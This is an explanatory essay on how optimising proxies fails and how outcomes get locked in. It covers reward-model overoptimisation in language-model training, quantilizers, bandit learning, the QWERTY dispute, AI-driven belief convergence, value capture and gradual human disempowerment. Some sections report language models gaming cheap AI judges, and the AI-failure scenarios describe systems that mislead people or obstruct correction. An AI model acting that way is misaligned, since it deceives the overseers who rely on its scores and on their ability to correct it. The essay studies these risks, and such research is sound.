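AI developers face this problem when they train language models on human preferences. They usually train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust the language model to score well on it. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models on its preferences, then optimised against a proxy while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose at first, roughly with the square root of how far the language model had moved from its original behaviour, and then stalled or fell. The fall was gentler with larger reward models and more training data.

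Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a similar design to measure how much extra data helps. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 answers and used the proxy to pick the best from samples of different sizes, with larger samples applying more optimisation pressure.

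The highest gold score a proxy could deliver grew only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that rule held exactly, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. The slow growth is more certain than the exact formula, because a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy preferences. Aouad and colleagues also derive the rule mathematically and conclude that developers should let optimisation pressure grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. But their derivation assumes that true rewards are normally distributed, the case where Goodhart effects are mildest, and they have not yet tested the rule with human judges.

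In a more realistic experiment, reported in *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer medical and scientific questions, with a cheap AI judge grading each answer against a checklist. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much also graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. In the medical run, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen about three points by step 600, while the cheap judge's score rose to 72%. In the science run, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

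The stronger judge is still a proxy, though a better one. The two curves could have moved in opposite directions because either judge's errors changed as the model changed, though a constant bias could not have caused this. Yang and colleagues found that the model's late answers had become repetitive and template-like, which is some evidence against that explanation. They also hid a random part of the checklist at each step so the model could not rely on any single item. With about half of it hidden, the fall in the science run shrank from 21.5 points to 16.4.

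A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports the same pattern in training methods that use no separate reward model. It is not universal, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so choosing by it does no harm. The paper also cites work by Khalaf and others (2025) in which true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then recover.

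In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers the true reward. They generated many small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees, and gave each a random true reward and a series of proxies. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That percentage depends on how they sampled the worlds and rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often real proxies fail. But it counts against treating collapse as the normal result of optimising an imperfect proxy.

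### Stopping early

Karwowski and colleagues explain the fall geometrically. Each possible way of behaving in one of their worlds corresponds to a point in a many-sided solid. The true reward and the proxy are directions, and the angle between them measures how much they disagree. If that angle is under 90 degrees, moving straight in the proxy's direction also raises true reward. But the agent eventually hits a wall of the solid and has to slide along it. The new direction still raises the proxy, but it may lower true reward.

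This picture gives a stopping rule for designers who are sure that the angle is at most θ. They should stop optimising the proxy when its gain per unit of change in behaviour drops below sin θ times its steepest possible rate. If θ is 30 degrees, the threshold is half that rate. Beyond that point, at least one true reward consistent with what they know would start to fall.

The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind of world. It gives up this much because it guards against the worst case, and so stops when most of the possible true rewards would still have risen. The rule also depends entirely on θ. If the proxy is worse than the designers believe, the rule may do no better than optimising without limit.

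### Choosing from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor proposed another kind of limit in 2016, the quantilizer, which chooses at random among high-scoring actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one, as a maximiser does. It starts from a base distribution of actions that people already trust, such as those a human might take in that situation, and ranks them by expected score. It then picks from the top fraction q, in proportion to how likely each action was in the base distribution. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formal definition.

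A quantilizer can make no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. With q at 1%, an action that had a one-in-a-million chance has at most a one-in-10,000 chance. If one of the million or so combinations of the railway's 20 switches is a disaster that the proxy rates as perfect, a maximiser chooses it every time. If all combinations are equally likely in the base distribution, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% chooses the disaster about once in 10,500 tries. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, even though nobody has checked any particular apple.

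A 1-in-10,500 chance of disaster is low for a single decision but high for a permanent policy, because after 10,500 independent decisions the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. If the disaster were irreversible, the designers would have to make q larger as the number of decisions grew, and the quantilizer would behave increasingly like its base distribution.

*Embedded Agency* raises further difficulties. It is unclear where a trusted distribution would come from, or how to estimate the harm it already contains. Designers can also keep improving apparent performance by accepting a little more risk each time, until the system fails, possibly without warning. And a quantilizer has no special reason to build successors that are quantilizers, so they might not have the same limit.

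Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue for a principled limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI, because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The experiments by Aouad and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues partly support them, since the researchers could see the peak only because they had a better judge, and no such judge exists for the value of the long-run future. But Karwowski and colleagues show that designers can find a safe stopping point without locating the peak if they can bound the proxy's error. Maier and colleagues also think the strong form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default under heavy optimisation, which the evidence so far does not establish. Their case for a limit does not depend on this claim. If overshooting could cause an irreversible loss of control, as they fear, even a modest chance of it might justify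 giving up some of the gains from optimisation.

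## Why search and learning can stop at a local optimum

Limiting optimisation pressure guards against a faulty objective, but a search can also end too soon. A planner who measures true value perfectly may still settle for a poor outcome, because every nearby change looks worse or because they never see the evidence that would change their mind. A population can also get stuck at a poor outcome, even if everyone in it chooses sensibly.

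### Climbing in fog

A forum post, *Parable of the flooding mountain range*, describes a mountaineer caught in thick fog while floodwater rises. He can see only a few metres, so he always walks towards the highest ground in sight. He reaches a hilltop and stays there because every direction leads down, then drowns when the water covers the hill.

Computer scientists call his method hill climbing. The climber compares the present position with its neighbours, moves to the highest one, and stops when no neighbour is higher. Here is a small landscape with two peaks:

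| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 4 |

A climber who starts anywhere from position 1 to position 5 ends at position 3, with a height of 5. One who starts further right ends at position 9, with a height of 9. The rule never allows a step down, so a climber at height 5 can only move to ground at least that high. Only position 3 and positions 8 to 10 are high enough, and small steps cannot get from one to the other without crossing lower ground. The climber at position 3 would need a single leap of five places to reach anything higher.

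The imaginary country in the first section was stuck in the same way. Real societies can change in many more directions than left and right, so there may be a ridge that leads around the valley but doesn't appear on a one-dimensional map. But with more directions, there are also more possible changes to search through.

Starting from several places widens the search. In this landscape, a random starting point leads to the higher peak with probability 6/11. If three climbers start independently, the chance that at least one finds it is about 91%. A commenter on the parable points out that the mountaineers could explore separately, come back, compare notes, and all go to the highest peak anyone had found. This works only while the water is low enough for them to get back. Searching from several starting points is also harder for a society than for a computer program, because a country can't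 live through several histories and then choose the best.

### When a rational learner gives up too soon

Unlike the mountaineer, who knows how high he is standing, people often can't tell how good an option is even after trying it, because the result depends partly on luck. Economists study this with the "two-armed bandit", an imaginary slot machine with two levers. The player can learn each lever's chance of paying out only by pulling it.

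*A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) applies the two-armed bandit problem to a shop that does not know how demand depends on price. The shop learns about a price only by charging it, and may lose sales with each experiment. Rothschild showed that even a shop that follows the best possible policy may never learn which price is best, and can settle permanently on a worse one.

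For example, a farmer may have to choose between two kinds of seed. The usual seed gives a good harvest in 60% of years. An untried seed gives one in either 80% or 20% of years, and the farmer is 80% confident that the higher figure is correct. The chance of a good harvest from the new seed is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. This is higher than the usual seed's 0.6, so even a farmer who cares only about the next harvest will try the new one.

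The odds that the new seed is good start at 4 to 1. A good harvest is four times as likely with good seed as with bad, so each good harvest multiplies the odds by four, and each failed harvest divides them by four. Judged by the next harvest alone, the new seed is worth planting only while the odds are at least 2 to 1. If the first harvest fails, the odds drop to 1 to 1, the new seed's expected success rate drops to 0.5, and the farmer goes back to the old seed. The farmer never returns to the new seed, because harvests from the old seed give no information about it and the odds stay at 1 to 1.

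More generally, this farmer gives up as soon as failures outnumber successes by one. Let f be the chance that this ever happens when the new seed is good. The first harvest fails with probability 0.2. If it succeeds, the farmer gives up only if later failures at some point outnumber later successes by two, which has probability f². So f = 0.2 + 0.8f², and the solution that applies is f = 1/4. A quarter of farmers with good seed abandon it forever, although each reasoned correctly from what they had seen.

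A farmer who keeps planting bad seed keeps getting evidence against it and is certain to stop eventually, but a farmer who abandons good seed gets no further evidence about it. The mistakes that last are therefore all rejections of good options, which biases this kind of learning towards whatever people already know well.

Patience helps, because a farmer who cares about later harvests will accept an expected loss this year in order to learn. The table shows the best policy for farmers who value each year's harvest at a fixed fraction of the previous year's:

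| Value of next year's harvest relative to this year's | Excess of failures at which the farmer gives up | Chance of abandoning good seed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1/16 |
| 0.95 | 3 | 1/64 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 1/256 |

If the farmer discounts the future at all, the chance of error never reaches zero. A survey, *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), points out that optimal learning is incomplete only with discounting, contrary to a common belief that it always is. Kelly proved in 1981 that the corresponding rule without discounting leads to complete learning. So a society that gave distant generations full weight would have reason to keep testing alternatives long after its living members would have stopped if they considered only themselves.

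Groups can do worse than a patient individual, because the person who experiments risks a worse result while everyone else learns from it. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) models people who choose in turn after seeing how earlier choices worked out, as customers do when they read online reviews. Each person seeks their own payoff, and nobody explores for the benefit of those who choose later. The group can fail badly at learning under a wide range of such behaviour, including some forms of optimism and pessimism about uncertain options. For example, a good restaurant with a few unlucky early reviews might never get the customers who would correct them.

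Such failures are not inevitable. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, found the exact condition under which a learner who never explores still does well in the long run. Roughly, the learner must be able to tell that an option is inferior from that option's results alone. If the farmer knew that one of the two seeds succeeds in 80% of years, a long-run success rate of 60% from the old seed would show that the new one was better. Without that knowledge, the farmer couldn't tell this from the 60% rate. People asking whether their own society is close to the best possible one usually lack such knowledge too, since they can't learn how good the alternatives are from their experience of that society.

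### How early choices can decide late outcomes

The farmer gets stuck because of missing information. People with full information about their present options can get stuck too, if an option becomes more valuable as more people choose it. Economists call this increasing returns. Increasing returns can produce path dependence, because a small early lead attracts more users, who enlarge it.

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, made this precise. In one version of the model, two technologies compete and each adopter's payoff depends on how many people have already chosen the same one. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on the subject, reproduces the figures:

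| Earlier adopters of the same technology | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first person compares a payoff of 10 from A with 4 from B and chooses A. That raises the payoff from A for the second person, who also chooses it, as does everyone after that. If the payoffs rise evenly between the figures shown, the first 100 adopters of A get 1,495 in total, whereas 100 adopters of B would have got 1,885. But the first 30 adopters of B, who correspond to the valley between the two peaks, would each have been worse off than they were with A, so nobody volunteers to be one of them.

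Chance can also decide the winner, as in the version Arthur set out in an earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Half the adopters naturally prefer technology A, half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. At first each person takes their favourite, so the lead rises and falls at random. Once one technology is far enough ahead, even people who prefer the other one choose it, and from then on its lead only grows. With Puffert's payoffs for this case, that happens at a lead of just over 20, which the market reaches after a little over 400 choices on average. Someone who knew everybody's preferences but not the order of arrival could predict that one technology would win, but not which.

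Small taxes or subsidies cannot undo the result, because the gap between the two options keeps widening. However, Arthur assumes that adopters must choose as soon as their old equipment wears out, that they ignore what later adopters will do, and that no company owns or promotes either technology. Critics later challenged all of these assumptions.

### The keyboard dispute

The best-known example of path dependence is the standard QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to a typewriter whose metal bars jammed if the typist struck keys in quick succession. Its inventor, Christopher Sholes, rearranged the keys to reduce the jams. At the start of the 1880s the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rivals without the jamming problem soon appeared. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was rapidly moving to QWERTY.

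David gives three reasons why the typewriter industry standardised on QWERTY. First, keyboards and typists' skills had to match. Second, each additional QWERTY typist made a QWERTY machine more useful to an employer, and each additional machine made the skill more useful to a typist. Third, retraining a typist was expensive, while altering a machine was becoming cheap, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. Touch typing started this process in the late 1880s because instructors had developed it for QWERTY from the beginning. David believes the industry chose "the wrong system", and cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s which found that retraining typists on a rival layout, patented by August Dvorak, paid for itself within ten days.

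Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak. In *Typing Errors* (*Reason*, 1996), they described problems with a Navy study that compared 14 typists retrained on Dvorak with 18 given more practice on QWERTY. The study calculated the two groups' gains differently. For the QWERTY group, it averaged several tests at the beginning and several at the end, and the averaging at the beginning alone cut the group's measured improvement by almost half. According to Earle Strong, another researcher, Dvorak himself ran the experiment, and he owned the patent on the keyboard.

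Strong ran a more careful test for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists training four hours a day needed well over 25 days to regain their old speed on the Dvorak layout. After that, they improved more slowly than ten matched typists who practised on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis also found that fast typists had won contests on other keyboards, so one lucky victory does not explain QWERTY's success. Kay (2013) goes further in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, arguing that QWERTY and its French and German relatives were highly efficient solutions to the problems of their time.

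The critics were more successful in disputing that the loss was large than in disputing that history mattered. Puffert notes that they never answered David's point that typing schools taught touch typing for QWERTY first. Puffert also cites an estimate by the ergonomics expert Donald Norman that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than the alternatives. The studies Liebowitz and Margolis prefer put the difference at 2% to 6%. Even if Norman is right, retraining everybody might cost more than it would gain.

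Liebowitz and Margolis accept that old choices persist, and that people often regret choices whose drawbacks nobody could have foreseen. They deny that markets stay with an inferior option when a better one is known and worth the cost of switching. The owner of technology B in Arthur's example, for instance, could sell it at a loss to the first 30 buyers and recover the money from later ones. In a 1998 encyclopedia entry, *Path Dependence*, they conclude that claims of harmful lock-in have no empirical support for private markets.

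The coal wagons on Britain's railways are a difficult case for that conclusion. Puffert reports Scott's estimate that replacing the small, antiquated wagons with large modern ones would have cut railway operating costs by about 56%. But the wagons had many separate owners, and the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. The old wagons survived until the government nationalised the railways and coal mines after the Second World War. Liebowitz and Margolis could reply that changing the property rights earlier might have cost more than it was worth, a possibility Scott did not examine.

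These examples support only a limited conclusion about the long-run future. Increasing returns can keep an inferior arrangement in place for decades, but the reward for ending it grows with the loss. That reward exists only if someone can see the loss and gain from removing it. A typing test can show that a keyboard is faster, and a firm can sell it. But a society that had settled on a poor idea of the good life would have no such test, and no firm could profit from changing the whole society. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves say that less is known about path dependence outside markets.

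### A loop between people and language models

Beliefs and values can also have increasing returns if people take popularity as evidence. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, worry that language models strengthen this effect. Developers train the models on what people write and prefer. The models then influence what people think, and therefore what later models learn. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this loop could make one set of beliefs dominant and persistent, even if false, while the alternatives fade.

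Their mathematical model has N agents, one AI and N − 1 people, who all estimate the same unknown number. At every step, each agent takes a new measurement with some random error. Each agent's private estimate is the average of its own measurements, and its aggregate belief combines that estimate with what it hears from others. The AI hears every person's aggregate belief, and every person hears the AI's. No agent sees the measurements behind another agent's belief.

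Trust determines how much weight a reported belief gets. The AI multiplies each person's stated confidence by λ₁, and each person multiplies the AI's by λ₂. A value of 1 means counting the other's confidence in full, and 0.1 means counting a tenth of it. Everyone mistakenly treats what they hear as independent evidence. The AI's belief already contains each person's own earlier opinion, so people count the same evidence twice, pass it back to the AI, and later count it again.

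One round trip through the loop multiplies old confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. The AI's confidence reaches N − 1 people, each of whom keeps a share λ₂, and the AI then takes back a share λ₁ from each of them. Qiu and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on whether this number is above 1:

- If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ ≤ 1, every agent's aggregate belief converges to the truth with probability 1.
- If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1, the probability that any given agent's aggregate belief converges to the truth is zero.

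After 50 round trips, a piece of evidence returns with about 117 times its original weight if the multiplier is 1.1, but only about half of one per cent of that weight if the multiplier is 0.9. Above the threshold, new measurements arrive at a steady rate while the weight of old ones grows exponentially, so the earliest evidence dominates permanently and everyone grows more certain. Each agent's private estimate still converges to the truth, because it is a simple average of that agent's own measurements. Everyone in the model therefore ends up with personal experience that contradicts the shared belief, but gives that experience almost no weight.

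Qiu and colleagues consider the threshold easy to exceed. With 100 people and one AI, both kinds of trust need to be only slightly above 0.1. But they note that people tend to trust each member of a large group less, and the same may be true of an AI. If it gives all its users together a total weight of 1, however many there are, the multiplier is λ₂, and the loop stays below the threshold as long as people discount the AI at all. The theorem also guarantees that the shared belief misses the truth, but not that it misses by much. The belief settles on a weighted average of early measurements, so if many people's early errors are independent, they may largely cancel out. The danger is greater if everyone starts with the same bias, which the model does not include.

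#### The simulation

Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, to see whether something similar happens with opinions in ordinary language. Each simulated person held an opinion on a question from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for young people. In each round, they consulted an "authority" that they believed to be an expert but was actually the same model summarising the group's opinions. They then revised their views, and another model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

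On all four topics the group converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. One topic was whether people would remember the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure for not retiring earlier. Opinions on it started in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly everyone was close to 0.9. The pattern held in eight runs with different topics and starting opinions.

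Some of that convergence may come from the language model itself rather than the loop. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) reports an experiment in which language-model agents revised their opinions either in groups or alone. After ten rounds, the variance of opinions had fallen by 70% to 86% in groups, depending on who could talk to whom, and by 44% among agents working alone. Almost all of the solo agents' drop came between the first two rounds, while the groups kept converging. So interaction does reduce diversity, but a simulation without a solo comparison will overstate how much. The simulated people in Qiu and colleagues' study also had no access to new evidence, which real people sometimes have.

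#### The chat logs

The third part of the study used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a website that offered free access to ChatGPT models. It covered 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts that users mentioned, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how widely the concepts were spread across it. Their main measure used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

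On that measure, diversity fell over the year among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. Both changes were statistically significant. On a measure that counted all concepts, diversity fell among users of both models.

Qiu and colleagues then checked whether the trend in diversity bent downwards when the website switched to a newer version of a model, on the theory that the new version had learned from more recent human data. It did at all three switches they could study. Most other measures of diversity agreed, but on one, diversity appeared to rise after the last switch. Something else may have changed at the same time, so the researchers also followed the most active 1% of users individually. All six measures pointed to lower diversity after new versions, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and say they are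 uncertain why the drops occurred.

Later research gives reasons for caution about these logs. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for six months. Individual users barely changed, but the group changed considerably, mostly because new users differed from earlier ones. They also found that WildChat contains unusually many expert users and a large amount of automated use. They studied tasks and writing style, not values, so they did not test the lock-in hypothesis directly. But a change in the mix of users could produce a falling trend without anybody changing their mind. The test of the hypothesis on individual users best addresses this problem, but it gave the weakest results.

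Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, examined 140,000 chat sessions and found that people settle into a way of using a chatbot very early and explore less than its open-ended design allows. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), however, reports that each participant raised a steadily wider range of topics over time. Both can be true, since a person may ask about more subjects in the same habitual way. Neither finding shows whether people's opinions are becoming more alike.

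*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) comes closer to addressing that question. In this experiment, 188 people described their values before and after talking to a chatbot. At the last measurement, the spread of their value profiles had fallen by 7.6% to 22.4%, depending on the chatbot, while it had risen by 11.5% in a comparison group. The profiles had become less varied in strength, but people had not become more similar in which values they put first, and the conversations shifted their priorities only temporarily. A temporary effect could still matter if people talk to chatbots every day, but the experiment provides no evidence of permanent convergence.

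The design of AI systems may also affect how far convergence goes. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) describes a simulation of 100 authors who write with a language model's help. Their diversity fell and then levelled off, at a lower point if the shared model kept learning from their writing. When the model adapted fully to each author instead of to the whole population, diversity ended about three times as high. Qiu and colleagues are less hopeful about personalised models, which they think would give each user a small echo chamber in place of a large shared one. Such a population could still remain diverse, and so keep alternatives available for others to copy, even if no individual in it was still learning.

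*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) leaves open how people and language models will behave together in the long run. Human life may keep adding enough independent variation to offset the narrowing, or people may come to rely on the models so much that this variation disappears. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites some early evidence for the first possibility, from an experiment in which AI-only groups lost diversity as they revised stories, while mixed groups of humans and AI kept a better balance. In Qiu and colleagues' model, however, new evidence arrives at every step but cannot correct the shared belief once the multiplier is above 1. Independent experience would help only if people gave it more weight than their own earlier opinions repeated back to them.

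## How institutions and competition put proxies in charge

In Qiu and colleagues' model, the whole group ends up holding a belief that nobody chose. Goals can come to dominate a society in a similar way. A country may pursue profits, test scores or growth because its institutions reward them, even if nobody decided that these were what mattered.

### From rat tails to markets

In 1902 the French colonial government in Hanoi, afraid of plague, offered a bounty for dead rats. The corpses piled up, so officials paid for tails instead, at one cent each. Soon rats without tails were running around the city, and some residents had started breeding rats for the money. When the government ended the scheme, people released their rats and the rat population surged.

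John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that the same mechanism operates in brains, markets, organisations and evolution. They describe it with four terms:

- A regulator is any person, institution or process with an apparent goal.
- The goal is the state of affairs that the regulator works towards.
- The agents are whatever the regulator rewards or selects.
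- The proxy is the output or trait of the agents that determines the reward.

In Hanoi, the government was the regulator, a smaller rat population was its goal, the residents were the agents and rat tails were the proxy. But a regulator need not be conscious. Opossums, for example, can give birth to more young than they have teats, so the newborns race to reach one. In 1920 a biologist described 18 newborns competing for 13 teats. Speed in this race is a proxy for health, but a less healthy newborn with unusually strong forearms can beat a healthier one. John and colleagues describe drug addiction in the same terms. The brain uses dopamine as a rough signal of how valuable an action is, and many drugs raise that signal directly without doing the person any good.

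John and colleagues propose that pressure towards proxy failure arises when the proxy affects what happens to the agents and the system is complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy without serving the goal. Breeding rats was one such way. Nobody has to look for these shortcuts, because random variation will eventually produce them and selection will spread those that take the least effort. They expect more complex systems to offer more shortcuts, but say that this still needs rigorous testing.

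Holmström and Milgrom's theory of pay made a similar prediction for employees, but it assumed that an employer designs the incentives. Here the incentives can arise without a designer, so a civilisation can end up optimising something that nobody chose.

Competitive pressure does not always make a proxy unreliable. Some signals cannot be faked because they depend directly on the goal. Others become inflated but stay informative, as when every candidate's score rises and the ranking stays the same.

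The journal published 20 commentaries with the article, and several disputed who decides what the goal is. Nonacs argued that a peahen who picks a showy mate has made no mistake, because attractive sons will give her more descendants. Pernu remarked that addiction is a success for the dopamine system. John and colleagues replied that no goal is correct for every purpose, so a claim of proxy failure must specify whose goal has failed. An economy could therefore be perfect at producing growth and still fail the people living in it.

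Kapeller and colleagues, and separately Watve, pointed out that a proxy can be poor before anyone optimises it. John and colleagues accepted this and now distinguish "open" failure, where the measure was always bad, from "closed" failure, where optimisation makes it worse. Relying more on the proxy may help with open failure but tends to aggravate closed failure.

### When people adopt the metric as their goal

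Hanoi's officials still wanted fewer rats, so they could recognise that the bounty had failed. *Value Capture*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024), is about people who lose that ability. Value capture begins when people or groups whose values are rich, subtle or still developing enter a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, usually a number. They adopt it without adapting it to their own circumstances, and "the simplified version takes over", as Nguyen says in an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026).

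Nguyen's main example comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the *US News and World Report* rankings of American law schools. Before the rankings, schools had different missions, such as legal research, corporate law or service to poor communities, and applicants had to think about which mission suited them. Afterwards, schools with unusual missions dropped in the rankings and lost donations and applicants, so most schools gave up their distinct missions. Administrators may have kept their old values and only responded to incentives, but most applicants seemed to care about the rankings directly, and assumed that the highest-ranked school was the best one for them. If the rankings disappeared, administrators could return to their old missions, but applicants who had never formed any other idea of a good school would have no earlier standard to go back to.

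Proxies can capture whole governments too. The United Nations publishes the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, its committee issued a long report explaining that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and became intensely interested in their rank, even though no concrete reward depended on it. Even a better measure than GDP could therefore capture governments.

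People can use a proxy without being captured by it. Someone who wants to be healthier might set a daily step target, check after a few months whether they feel any better, and drop the target if they don't. This check works only because they still have a fuller idea of health to compare the target with. Nguyen also describes a less visible form of capture, "application capture", which a survey of someone's values would not reveal. For example, an academic may sincerely say that they care about truth and understanding, yet judge every paper they write by its citations.

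This makes value capture more dangerous for the long run than ordinary mismeasurement. When a number is merely wrong, people notice that life is going worse than it suggests, so they have a reason to replace it. After capture, they look at the number and conclude that all is well. The remedies in earlier sections, such as a stronger judge or a regular change of proxy, all depend on somebody who can still tell better from worse.

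Still, value capture is rarely complete. Espeland, Sauder and Merry saw the rankings' effects, and so can anybody who keeps some distance from the rankings. Nguyen also accepts that people often choose a metric because it motivates them, and that step counters get people to walk more. His examples show that capture is common, but not that a whole society can lose every independent standard.

### AI systems that pursue what is easy to measure

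Christiano's "slow-rolling catastrophe" extends this problem to AI. As Clarke (2020) explains in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, people would build AI systems around measurable proxies and use them in policing, lawmaking and business. The systems would perform well on those proxies, so people would give them more and more influence. By the time the proxies diverged from what people care about, humanity could no longer take that influence back.

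The scenario does not require AI systems to kill anybody. As Clarke notes, it counts as a permanent catastrophe only if the bad arrangement is locked in, and Christiano's original post does not fully explain why it would be. Clarke suggests five factors:

| Factor | How it would protect the bad proxies | A precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term incentives | Anyone who stops using the systems falls behind rivals who continue | Power companies kept burning fossil fuels |
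| Regulatory capture | People who profit from the systems lobby against limits | Five oil companies spent €251 million lobbying the EU from 2010 |
| Genuine ambiguity | The official figures look excellent, and critics have only a vague sense that something is wrong | Māori at first gained from trade with the British |
| Dependency | Society cannot run without the systems, and people stop learning the skills to replace them | Early farmers became too numerous to go back to foraging |
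| Opposition | The systems mislead people or obstruct attempts to change them | The British in New Zealand turned to confiscation and war |

Clarke thinks incentives, lobbying and ambiguity would mostly delay a correction, while dependency and opposition could make the loss permanent. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who commented on the post, also gave dependency and opposition the most weight.

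New Zealand is Clarke's closest analogy. The Māori were its only inhabitants in 1769. Tribes without guns suffered terribly in the wars that followed, so each tribe had good reason to trade land for weapons, although the sales weakened the Māori as a whole. In 1848 the British bought more than 30% of the country for the equivalent of about NZ$225,000 today. Once established, the settlers no longer needed Māori goodwill. The case shows how people can lose control of their future through a series of trades that each made sense. But the Māori lost control to other people with aims of their own, so the case is weaker evidence about proxies.

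A more direct example is CompStat, a system that tracked crime figures in US police departments and influenced officers' pay and promotion. Cities became safer at first, but officers then began to under-report crime. One year, New York's official crime rate was down 80%, while officers told interviewers that the real fall was about 40%. The manipulation was eventually discovered, but Clarke worries that similar tampering by AI systems would be harder to detect, because it is hard to see how they reach their decisions. Shah replied that machine-learning systems are easier to inspect than human brains, though he agreed that a system that replaced a whole institution might be harder to understand than the institution itself.

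Clarke calls the historical evidence "far from decisive" and recommends searching for cases where the same factors did not lead to lock-in. Without that search, the precedents show that each factor can operate, but not how often people overcome it.

### Gradual disempowerment

Clarke's factors explain how bad proxies might survive once AI systems are pursuing them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask in *Gradual Disempowerment* why economies, states and cultures serve people at all. One reason is that people vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy. The other, which they consider easy to overlook, is that these institutions cannot function without human work and thought. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Most companies therefore have to sell things that people want, and states that depend on taxes from workers have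 a reason to keep those workers productive and reasonably content.

If AI does the work more cheaply, this second support disappears. Companies that insist on close human oversight fall behind those that do not. As wages fall, consumers have less influence over production. A state that taxes AI profits instead of workers has less reason to represent its citizens. These changes can happen without any AI system plotting against people, and they reinforce one another because companies can spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and public opinion.

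The argument also suggests that GDP has been a fairly good proxy so far because people do most of the producing and buying. Suppose GDP rises from 100 to 1,000 while household spending rises from 70 to 100. People are richer, but household spending has fallen from 70% to 10% of GDP, and most of the economy now serves some other purpose. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative disempowerment". In the "absolute" version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs while GDP soars.

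*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted AI progress. If progress stalled while companies still needed human workers, the main mechanism would stall too, though a temporary halt would only postpone the problem.

Another reply is that people can keep control without doing the work. In *Can goodness compete?*, a talk from 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates labour from the values that direct it. Parents can hire a security guard to protect their children without doing any of the guarding themselves. People might similarly own AI systems that earn money and defend them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that shares, redistribution or a basic income could keep people wealthy, at least in the milder version. The disagreement is about whether people could hold on to those claims once nobody depended on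 their labour. There is little historical evidence on this because, as Kulveit and colleagues say, institutions have always depended on human labour.

### Competition as an optimiser

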